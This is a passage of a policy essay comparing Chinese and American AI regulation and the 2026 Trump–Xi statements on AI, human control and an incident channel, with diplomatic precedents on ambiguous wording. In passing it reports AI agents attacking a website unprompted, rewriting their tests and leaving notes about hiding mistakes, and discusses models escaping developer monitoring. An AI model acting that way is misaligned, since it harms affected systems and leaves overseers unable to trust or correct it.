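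So far, though, the policy has no equivalent of the 2,000 questions. It asks agencies and companies to "research" security technologies and "explore" an evaluation system, but sets no threshold for passing. Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations offered only limited guidance on autonomous agents. The 2026 documents give more guidance, but they don't specify how often an agent may ignore a stop command.

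Two later steps may change this. In September 2026 the CAC published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which extends to agents and open-source models, according to Mills. In November officials announced plans for AI safety standards covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary that draws partly on Bloomberg, describes them as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. The summary gives no timetable, and the standards do not yet exist.

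### The American counterpart

American state laws have almost the opposite purpose from the Chinese chatbot measures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk rather than the opinions a chatbot expresses. It defines that risk to include a model that evades the control of its developer or user and, in a single incident, contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

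The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the use of models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. China's 2023 measures do not cover internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

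In California, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's reports of models leaving notes about hiding mistakes would probably not meet the risk requirement, so state officials might learn of such behaviour only if a company chose to disclose it.

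New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires published safety frameworks, but it shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

Both laws rely on companies to write their own safety rules and follow them. Neither state examines a model before release or issues anything like a filing number. China's system gives regulators more power, including official tests and the ability to stop a launch, but the Californian law is much clearer that the problem is a system escaping control. A regulator that combined the two approaches would test agents for that behaviour before release.

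The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would override conflicting state rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Bessent telling CNBC in May 2026 that cooperation with the government had been entirely "voluntary by the companies". By November, Trump was also rejecting global rules.

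A voluntary arrangement can still involve close contact between government and companies. Bessent also disclosed that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release new models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). A company that wants federal contracts and export licences has reasons to listen, even if no law requires it to. Outsiders have no published rule for checking an informal arrangement like this, whereas the pass marks in the Chinese standard are at least public.

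The US government also cares what models output. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits which large language models federal agencies may buy. Models must be truthful and politically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments that the user has not asked for. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the government cancels because of a violation.

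The American rule has a narrower reach than China's. An American company whose chatbot fails the test loses one very large customer but can still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company whose chatbot fails cannot launch it. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would make a general American rule on chatbots' politics very hard to defend in court. The administration's language is less restrained when it comes to AI abroad. The Fudan researchers quote Bessent as wanting to build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them to the world.

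### What Beijing mainly means

Western analysts often read Beijing's calls for controllable AI as a defence of state supervision. China Media Project sees the CAC as enforcing an "expansively political view of AI safety" through its tests. Sheehan and Singer also expect politics to keep driving the binding rules. The evidence for this reading is strong. Companies must meet exact numerical standards for political speech but are given only general aspirations for runaway systems, and regulators usually set numerical standards for their priorities.

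Others think China's fear of runaway AI is sincere. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, argued in Time in August 2025 that Americans wrongly assumed China did not care about the subject. After the May 2026 summit, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Anthropic's Mythos model had sharpened concern "in both capitals" about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The policy on agents supports this view because it mentions loss of control in a document for Chinese companies and officials, where doing so could win Beijing no credit with foreign diplomats.

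Lizzi C. Lee, also of the Asia Society, describes a different worry in the same forum. According to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or a pretext for cutting off access. They then began to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking agents and keep them from China while Chinese telecom and logistics networks remained exposed. On this account, Beijing fears AI that works as intended but serves someone else. The Fudan researchers express a similar concern, describing the shared danger mainly as terrorists and criminals misusing powerful models.

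Many Chinese experts also doubt that agents could escape at all. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that American scenarios assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. They disagree about how well such limits hold, but can still take the problem seriously. The limits are sensible engineering, though they help less once an agent has acted on other people's computers.

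State supervision explains most of the binding rules written so far, and the policy on agents shows that at least some regulators now worry about the systems themselves. The standards announced in November should be better evidence of that worry than speeches. If the standards require agents to pass a test of whether they stop when told to, that would show that Beijing has begun to test for loss of control, as it already tests for political content.

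## What each government said about the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and each time their governments gave separate accounts of what the two leaders had said about AI. The accounts largely agree that there should be a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but differ on what these are for. Xi spoke of misuse in September and of safety risks in November, while Trump resisted new rules. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, spoke at length about AI three times and stressed a different danger each time.

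### Beijing in May

Bessent gave the first American account of the AI talks in a CNBC interview on 14 May, during the summit. He said the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported for Reuters that they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

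Such a protocol guards against a criminal or terrorist group using a model that does exactly what the group wants, so it could succeed completely without making any model better aligned. It is a form of state control, proposed by a government that usually objects to regulating AI. Lawder's report does not explain how either side would verify that the other was complying.

Bessent also said that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and he thought China was willing to discuss guardrails because of that lead. He added, "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation." On this view, the leading country can safely discuss guardrails as long as they do not slow it down.

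The Wall Street Journal had reported a wider agenda that included models that escape control and autonomous weapons that behave in uncontrolled ways. Models that escape control concern control of the system, while attacks by non-state actors concern control by the state, since the remedy is to decide who may have the technology.

The item on weapons is harder to classify. The usual question about autonomous weapons is who decides to fire, which is control of the decision. But the reported worry was about weapons that behave in ways nobody intended, and a human in the loop would not prevent that if the weapon gave misleading information to the person approving the shot. According to Lawder's report of the interview, Bessent stressed only one of the three risks, the one about non-state actors. The other two may have come up in private, or the delegations may have found it easier to agree about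 terrorists than about their own companies and armies.

The American fact sheet on the summit was mostly about trade. The risk-research company Kharon describes it as emphasising orders for Boeing aircraft, farm purchases, and two new boards for trade and investment. In the same article Shedd, a former US intelligence official, notes that the summit ended without a joint statement: "That tells me a lot." The lack of a statement probably means less than Shedd thinks, because Biden and Xi issued none in Lima either, and both governments still published the sentence on nuclear weapons.

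China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only the dialogue. Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua scholar who favours a dialogue on terminology, gave a fuller reason for the talks than either government had. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she pointed to the pace of AI development and "the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI systems". She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

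### The first round, inside the trade talks

The two governments took four months to hold a first round of AI talks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, the analyst who had written about Mythos after the May summit, told Reuters that the officials were "unlikely to solve any major problems". He thought they would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Neither government's September announcement on AI contains a definition.

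Washington also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing, Nikkei reported. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* connected this plan with that summer's stories about rogue agents. "AI-directed" can describe misuse, such as a hacker telling a model to break into a bank, or misalignment, such as a model breaking into a website that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July. A government can respond to the hacker with police and export controls, but it needs the developer's help to find out why the model attacked the website.

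Nine days before Xi's talks at the White House, Guo gave the year's clearest Chinese diplomatic statement about loss of control. A journalist asked him about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development, and Guo replied that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also mentioned the third version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before, and spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary risks", presumably meaning dangers in the technology itself and dangers that arise when people use it.

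Guo proposed the same remedies Xi had given the Politburo in 2025: laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules. He feared a loss of control over AI systems and relied on the state to prevent it. Control of AI systems and state control of the companies that build them are compatible here, since a regulator can order a company to build a system that stops on command. But Guo gave no standard by which a regulator, or an American, could tell whether the company had done so. He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

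China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman gave the dialogue one sentence in a statement about tariffs and investment. The ministry called it the first dialogue although the two governments had met in Geneva in 2024, when White House and State Department officials led the American delegation and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one.

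Moving the discussion to the trade teams has a practical advantage, because they meet often and Bessent can speak to Trump directly. But trade negotiators exchange concessions, and a government should not withhold a warning about a dangerous model to get better trade terms. Finance and commerce officials are also not the obvious people to discuss how a targeting system or an AI agent fails, although either side may have brought technical staff.

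### The talks at the White House

Trump and Xi both mentioned AI in their opening remarks on 24 September, according to *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders* (Wang, 2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai were among the guests due at the dinner that evening.

In the talks, Xi said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". He said they could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". They should also maintain human control over AI technologies and make sure AI serves human progress. This account comes from *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Guangming Online.

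In its account of the talks, Xinhua mentioned only misuse and abuse, which are dangers that come from users, although Guo had warned about AI getting out of control just the week before. An agent that rewrites its tests, or leaves itself notes about hiding mistakes, does so without anyone misusing it. Xi's request for human control comes directly after the mention of misuse and abuse, so in English, as in Chinese, it suggests control by the state. Xi did not say how that control could be checked.

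His public wording may have been stronger. Stan (2026) ran the next day under the headline *‘Always under human control’*, but Xinhua's English report of the talks does not include "always". The word may come from an interpreter at the opening remarks.

Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Four months earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had presented guardrails as a subject of the Beijing summit. The two remarks are compatible if Bessent meant barriers against terrorists and Trump meant limits on American companies. Chinese negotiators could reasonably have been unsure which of the two Washington was offering.

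Trump was objecting to state control, at least where it would bind American developers. Pre-release tests and mandatory incident reports would also count as new guardrails, and a government that rules them out has to trust companies to keep control of their systems.

### An "SI Dialogue" and an "AI Dialogue"

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and China published its list of outcomes the following day. The sentences on AI match almost word for word. The Korea Times quotes the American version, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published China's version in English.

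| | White House fact sheet | China's list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
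| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

In the Chinese list, the item comes between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. Neither version mentions human control, misuse, weapons or safety. The phrase Xi had used in the talks is not in the text both governments negotiated. "Risks and benefits" is broad enough for each side to raise any topic it likes, which may be why both could accept it.

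The two governments contradict each other about the name. Trump wants all American documents to use "super intelligence", a term he calls "much more accurate", and the White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz also reported. On the same Saturday, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to comment on the Americans' use of 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence") instead of "artificial intelligence" in presenting the visit's results. In the exchange, which Xinhua reported in Chinese, the spokesperson answered that China took the American position seriously and "respects" the American wording (尊重美方的提法). The spokesperson added that all parties could go on discussing the matter and seek consensus, which suggests that they had not yet reached one.

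Beijing has a practical reason to keep the older name, though the spokesperson did not give one. Researchers reserve *chaoji zhineng* for machines that far surpass people, so a Chinese regulator could reasonably conclude that a channel for *chaoji zhineng* incidents does not cover a misbehaving shopping agent. The American usage includes such agents. If both governments used the new name, they could still disagree about what it covers, whereas anyone who reads both lists can see the existing mismatch.

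### What the incident channel is for

Neither September text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, and both governments understood its purpose because the Cuban missile crisis had just shown what could go wrong. There has been no equivalent AI event that Washington and Beijing would both recognise as the thing to prevent.

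Nuclear accidents offer a closer comparison. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The state still has to judge whether the amounts matter, but it knows what kind of event to report. An equivalent requirement for AI would have to specify whether states must report harm, the risk of harm, or behaviour the developer did not intend.

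Bessent clarified the channel's scope a little in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's text, reports that the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. "Serious" sets a threshold, and "models" emphasises the technology rather than a military unit. Under that description, the American government would have to warn Beijing about an American model, a more demanding promise than complaining about a Chinese one.

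It could still miss a lot. Models from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, which has users all over the world, including in China. Washington might have judged this serious, or might have treated it as a private dispute that the companies had already settled. A theft of model weights would probably qualify, though it involves no misalignment. The notes one model left for itself about concealing mistakes probably would not qualify, because they harmed nobody, although they are better evidence of a problem controlling the system than a theft would be.

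A government can also report only what it knows. OpenAI did not disclose its agents' activity on the German wiki until outside researchers found it. The published American rules on reporting come mainly from the states, and California's applies only when the risk is grave. In China, companies have to report illegal content and, in some sectors, faults in their agents, so the CAC may be more likely to learn of problems early. Telling the Americans would then be a political decision. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the line between the two ministries was working.

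The two countries kept military emergencies separate from the AI channel. After its eight numbered outcomes, the Chinese list says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported the two arrangements together, and they may well overlap. If an autonomous drone fired without an order over the South China Sea, officers would presumably use the military channel, but the cause might be an AI model that only the experts in the AI channel could discuss. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the AI channel without mentioning the armed forces.

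### Bessent's speech before Shenzhen

The American sentence closest to Xi's formula is in the same speech, where Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

The Pentagon uses "judgment" for what a commander must exercise over a weapon, and "command" is also a military term. But Bessent applied these words to the whole technology, and the first half of his sentence is about tests that developers run before they release a model. He was therefore describing control of the system in language used for control of decisions. Developers and testers would hold that control over advanced models. He did not say what failure he had in mind, but the obvious candidate is a model that behaves unexpectedly after release, since misuse by a terrorist would not remove human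 judgment from command.

In May Bessent wanted best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors. By November the term "best practices" also covered testing and human judgment, which are subjects in misalignment research too. The change should not be overstated, because Bessent was describing what he expected the dialogue to discuss and did not announce an agreement. He also said that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

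An exchange of testing methods could still be useful. China could explain how it tests chatbots before filing, and the United States could explain how CAISI measures a model's hacking ability. Neither kind of test was designed to check whether an agent stops when told to, and revealing that gap might be the most valuable result of an honest exchange.

It is unclear whether the two governments have had the chance to compare testing methods. Both had promised another exchange in or by November, and Reuters wrote before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview on his return mentions the dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean the presidents' own meeting. If so, both sides can claim to have kept the promise, though the presidents could hardly have compared testing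 methods in a few minutes. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

### Shenzhen

Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen in November, Xi wanted the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI, and to ensure that AI always remained under human control. His request in Washington in September had mentioned misuse and abuse instead of safety risks. A system can be unsafe without anyone misusing it, so the November wording leaves more room for misalignment. It also still covers hacking and spying, because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", also means security.

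Xi suggested communication and coordination as the means, but the sentence included no way for either government to check whether the other had kept its AI under control.

Trump again disagreed about rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xinhua did not report the warning. It chose those of Trump's views that suited Beijing, including his remarks on the stable development of relations and his statement that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. A reader who saw only that account could easily assume that Trump had listened to Xi on AI without objecting.

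Xi wanted a result, that AI stays under human control, while Trump rejected a means, regulation by governments around the world. Someone could want that result and still want companies to be free to reach it in their own way, which is roughly how a voluntary system works. Trump's objection conflicts with Xi's request only on the question of who would notice if a company failed to keep its AI under human control.

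### "Autonomous for major military actions"

The next day Bessent described the agreement on military AI to CNBC in three ways, in remarks that AsiaOne carried from Reuters. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

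Those phrases would permit very different weapons. A rule that humans must be involved in "any" decision a machine makes may forbid an air-defence battery that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval, unless switching it on counts as involvement. A rule that covers only "major military actions" probably wouldn't apply to intercepting one missile. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

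The narrow version seems most likely to reflect what the leaders said. Bessent used "major" twice, and a rule covering every military decision would go well beyond the Pentagon's own directive, which allows some weapons to select and engage targets unaided. An administration that had told its armed forces to adopt AI faster seems unlikely to have given up that latitude in a short meeting. The narrow promise would change little, since neither army is likely to start a major operation without a human being involved. The press has used both versions, and Udinmwen's article has appeared under one title about "any military decisions" and another about "major military strikes".

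All three phrases are about control of the decision. In each, a person controls military action, and the failure is a machine that starts or escalates a war on its own. None of them requires the machine to give that person accurate information, so a commander who approved an attack on a misaligned system's advice would not have broken the agreement. According to Reuters' paraphrase, Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" but did not say what they were.

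Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of this, and Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing about military AI. In May, China confirmed within days the part of Bessent's news that it accepted, and in September it published its own list almost at once. Two weeks of silence after Shenzhen suggest either that the leaders only had a conversation, which Bessent overstated as an agreement, or that Beijing wants to announce the agreement later in its own words. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" may refer to a document, but people talk like that on television without one.

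There are reasons not to read China's silence as a denial. Its papers for the UN talks already call for human control of weapons, which goes further than the narrow version. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, sets Chinese military policy, and its members would probably not be quick to endorse a remark by a US Treasury secretary. China had also accepted the similar sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. But Beijing published that sentence in its own account of the Lima meeting, and it could have done the same here with one line.

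The American position is also inconsistent. In the same week, American diplomats at the UN conference in Geneva refused a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. As far as anyone knows, Bessent's agreement is not binding, has no procedure, and does not affect American companies, which probably explains why an administration so wary of guardrails could welcome it. He separated the agreement from the competition between the two countries. In the interview he mentioned "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday.

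### Before Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of the time, because the Shenzhen meeting did not settle the planned tariff cuts or the future of the trade truce. If the governments publish matching lists, as they did in September, and the Chinese list leaves out the military agreement, the omission will be notable.

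Until then, the public record consists of the statements below. Most of them commit only the person who made them. The exceptions are the two September lists, which are also the vaguest.

| Date | Who | Kind of text | What it says | Which meaning fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent | Television interview | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Control by the state |
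| May, days later | Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry remark | A dialogue between governments will open | None stated |
| 15 September | Guo Jiakun | Press briefing | Safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" | Control of the system as the aim, control by the state as the means |
| 24 September | Xi | Chinese readout | Prevent misuse and abuse; maintain human control | Mostly control by the state |
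| September summit | Trump | Remarks in the press | Reluctant to add guardrails | Opposes control by the state |
| 25 September | White House | Fact sheet | An "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | Left open |
| 26 September | China | List of outcomes | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" | Left open |
| 10 November | Bessent | Prepared speech | Test models before release; keep human judgment "in command" | Mostly control of the system |
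| 19 November | Xi | Chinese readout | Guard against safety risks; AI always under human control | Probably control of the system, though control by the state also fits |
| 19 November | Trump | Remarks in the press | Regulation could hamper innovation | Opposes control by the state |
| 20 November | Bessent | Television interview | No major military operation without a human involved | Control of the decision |

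## Whether a joint statement could hide the difference

Officials could quickly draft a joint statement on AI for Trump and Xi to issue in Miami. Xi has asked that AI always remain under human control, and Bessent has said that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Both leaders could sign a statement saying so without conceding anything. Many readers would assume that the two governments had also dealt with misaligned AI, because "human control" sounds as though it covers that danger.

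### Why negotiators choose vague words

Diplomats call deliberately ambiguous wording "constructive ambiguity." The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* defines it as choosing a word ambiguous enough for both parties to accept, usually without giving up their contradictory positions. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* credits the technique to Henry Kissinger, who led US diplomacy for much of the 1970s.

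Diplomats used ambiguous wording to cover disagreements before Kissinger. After the Six-Day War of 1967, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as some of the territories and Arab governments could read it as all of them. The French text, *des territoires occupés*, leans towards the Arab reading. Egypt, Jordan and Israel accepted the resolution, and Egypt and Israel based their 1979 peace treaty on it. The argument over how much of the West Bank it covers continues.

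Vague wording helps negotiators conclude talks. According to YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), moderate ambiguity can be useful if every side knowingly accepts it to end the talks on a positive note and keep a conflict from escalating. The parties also have to judge how much ambiguity future leaders and voters will tolerate. The article's examples include New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Troitskiy's *When is 'Enough' Enough?* adds the Iran nuclear deal and the 1990 talks about NATO and German reunification.

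These cases are good evidence that ambiguity helps negotiators reach an agreement, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Russia and the West still argue over whether anyone promised in 1990 that NATO would not expand, and the Minsk agreements did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. The Brookings article blames constructive ambiguity for prolonging and eventually dooming the Oslo process between Israelis and Palestinians, whose negotiators had postponed the questions of borders, refugees and Jerusalem. *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* is more hopeful about Oslo, Bosnia and Northern Ireland, arguing that an ambiguous agreement can draw former enemies into talking if they deal reasonably with the parts left open. That is a big condition, because parties who trusted each other to be reasonable would have less need for vague wording.

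Ambiguity is safest when both sides know exactly what they have left open and the matter can wait. AI meets neither condition well. Israeli and Arab diplomats knew which hills and towns they were arguing about, but an American and a Chinese official who agree on "human control" may not notice that one is thinking of a missile crew and the other of a licensing office. The Oslo negotiators could also put off the question of Jerusalem for five years and expect to return to the same city, whereas AI will keep changing while diplomats delay.

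### Agreeing on a principle or on a result

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that people with opposed beliefs can share laws through what he called incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on one thing without working out how it connects to everything else they believe.

People sometimes agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies. Sunstein noted that people agree murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. People can also agree on a result for different reasons. Two voters can support the same law protecting endangered species, one out of a duty to nature and the other because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

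In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) mainly recommended agreement on results. He observed that when participants in a legal dispute disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Judges must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues whose philosophies they reject, so they settle who wins and give a narrow reason.

The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons fits this recommendation well. Washington and Beijing may have had different reasons for it, but both could picture the same result, a person deciding whether to launch. By contrast, "AI should always remain under human control" states a shared principle but leaves the results open. Sunstein called such an agreement "incompletely specified" and pointed out that people who never agreed to the principle often decide what it means in practice. For example, when the US Congress told regulators to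 make rules that were "feasible" or left "a margin of safety", agency staff had to choose the numbers.

That arrangement works tolerably well inside one country because a court can overrule the agency, but no one can overrule both Washington and Beijing. Each government would decide for itself what the AI principle required, and the companies that train the models would make many of those decisions even though they never signed it.

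### One text in two languages

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties whose language versions differ. Versions that the parties have adopted as authentic carry equal authority, unless the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters must presume that a term means the same in each version. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove, they must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose.

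The International Court of Justice used this rule in 2001 to interpret its own statute. The English text lets the court indicate measures that "ought to be taken" while a case is pending, where the French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". Based on the statute's purpose, the court held that its interim orders are binding. The ruling went against the United States, which had treated such an order as advice when Arizona executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, in 1999.

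Article 33 does not govern readouts, since they are separate accounts with no common text to reconcile. A joint statement would not automatically fall under the rule either, because the convention covers only agreements that states intend international law to govern. If the two leaders signed a purely political sentence on human control, Chinese and English readers could understand it differently for decades, as they already have with one verb about Taiwan.

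### "Acknowledge"

President Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to China ended with the Shanghai Communiqué. In the English text, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025), the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and it "does not challenge that position". The verb let Washington take note of a claim without adopting it. The American government also "acknowledges the Chinese position" on one China in the official English text of the *Joint Communique* (1979), which opened diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979.

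The Chinese verb changed from *renshidao* (认识到), "to be aware of", in 1972 to *chengren* (承认), which can mean to recognise or to admit, in 1979. The 1979 Chinese text also uses *chengren* where the English has "recognizes", in the sentence on the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. A Chinese reader therefore sees Washington taking the same position on the government and the claim, but in the English text it recognises the government and only acknowledges the claim.

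Michel Oksenberg reported the change to his superiors on the National Security Council staff two days after the communiqué took effect, in *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979). The American side had worked entirely from the English during the final negotiations and, he wrote, "never saw the Chinese translation". Stapleton Roy, an American diplomat in Beijing, had noticed the verb late on 15 December 1978, in a copy that the Chinese handed over that day. His office did not alert Washington because Chinese officials had assured it that the choice made no difference, several dictionaries supported this, and the announcement was imminent.

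Oksenberg expected critics to complain that *chengren* was the stronger word, and drafted three answers: both sides had worked from the English; the United States had signed nothing, and its view was the one expressed in English; and British governments, whose own communiqué with Beijing used *chengren*, also translated it as "acknowledge". His superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, underlined "expressed in the English" and wrote "Yes" beside it. These are good arguments for a text without authentic versions, but the first two would have been much weaker if the communiqué had been a treaty in two equally authoritative languages.

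The wording allowed the two countries to open embassies on 1 March 1979. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and treats any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of "grave concern". In 1982 Washington told Beijing that it intended to reduce those arms sales gradually, after privately assuring Taiwan that it had not agreed to a date for ending them. Members of Congress still disagree over the verb "acknowledges". Resolutions before the current Congress would restate that the United States "acknowledges" China's claim without affirming it, and another would abandon the policy.

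The ambiguous verb in the 1979 US-China communiqué worked reasonably well, in that the dispute over Taiwan has lasted nearly half a century without a war. But both governments knew from the start what they disagreed about, and each put its own reading on record. The United States also passed a statute on Taiwan within months, whereas it has no federal law defining human control of AI.

### The 2015 promise on cyber theft

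In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a much tighter sentence, under which neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". American officials had leaked that they were considering sanctions on Chinese beneficiaries of such theft, and the threat seemed to work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The *Statement for the Record* (2015), testimony to a House of Representatives committee, recounts that the two sides also promised a high-level dialogue on cybercrime and hotline links.

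The sentence rested on an American distinction between spying for national security, which Washington regarded as normal, and spying for a company's profit, which it regarded as unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* judged that Beijing appeared to accept that distinction for the first time. Two months after the agreement, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, adopted almost the same words. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, doubts they would have done so without the American and Chinese example.

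Chinese theft of American intellectual property fell after the agreement, although it is hard to say how much of the decline the sentence caused. In June 2016 the security company FireEye found that hackers backed by the Chinese government had stopped stealing it wholesale. Carrier Management (2016) reported that they had still broken into at least two American companies that year. The hackers installed "back doors" for later spying, but FireEye saw no sign that they had taken data. Both companies had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after military or official secrets, which the agreement did not protect. FireEye dated the start of the decline to 2014, a year before the summit.

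The United States later accused China of breaking the promise, and a US trade investigation under Trump's first administration set out the complaints. Christopher Painter, who had been Obama's senior cyber diplomat, favoured punishing any violation but told Inside Cybersecurity it was "not clear" that the investigation's report had shown one. Burke offers several explanations for the breakdown. Beijing may never have meant to comply for long, or Xi may have considered the promise a personal understanding with Obama that lapsed when Trump took office.

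Burke also suggests that the leaders failed to define the line between commercial and security spying. Many technologies have both commercial and military uses. A stolen turbine blade design could improve an airliner or a fighter jet, and a hacker's superiors can always say they wanted it for the jet. The American position became harder to defend when Trump's officials began to treat economic security as part of national security, which also blurred the line.

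Even so, this sentence was more specific than any the two presidents have exchanged on AI. It said who must refrain, from doing what, and for what purpose. FireEye, a private company, could then count break-ins and compare them with the promise, and officials could argue about whether it had been breached. Nobody could do a similar check on the request that AI remain under human control.

### "Strategic stability"

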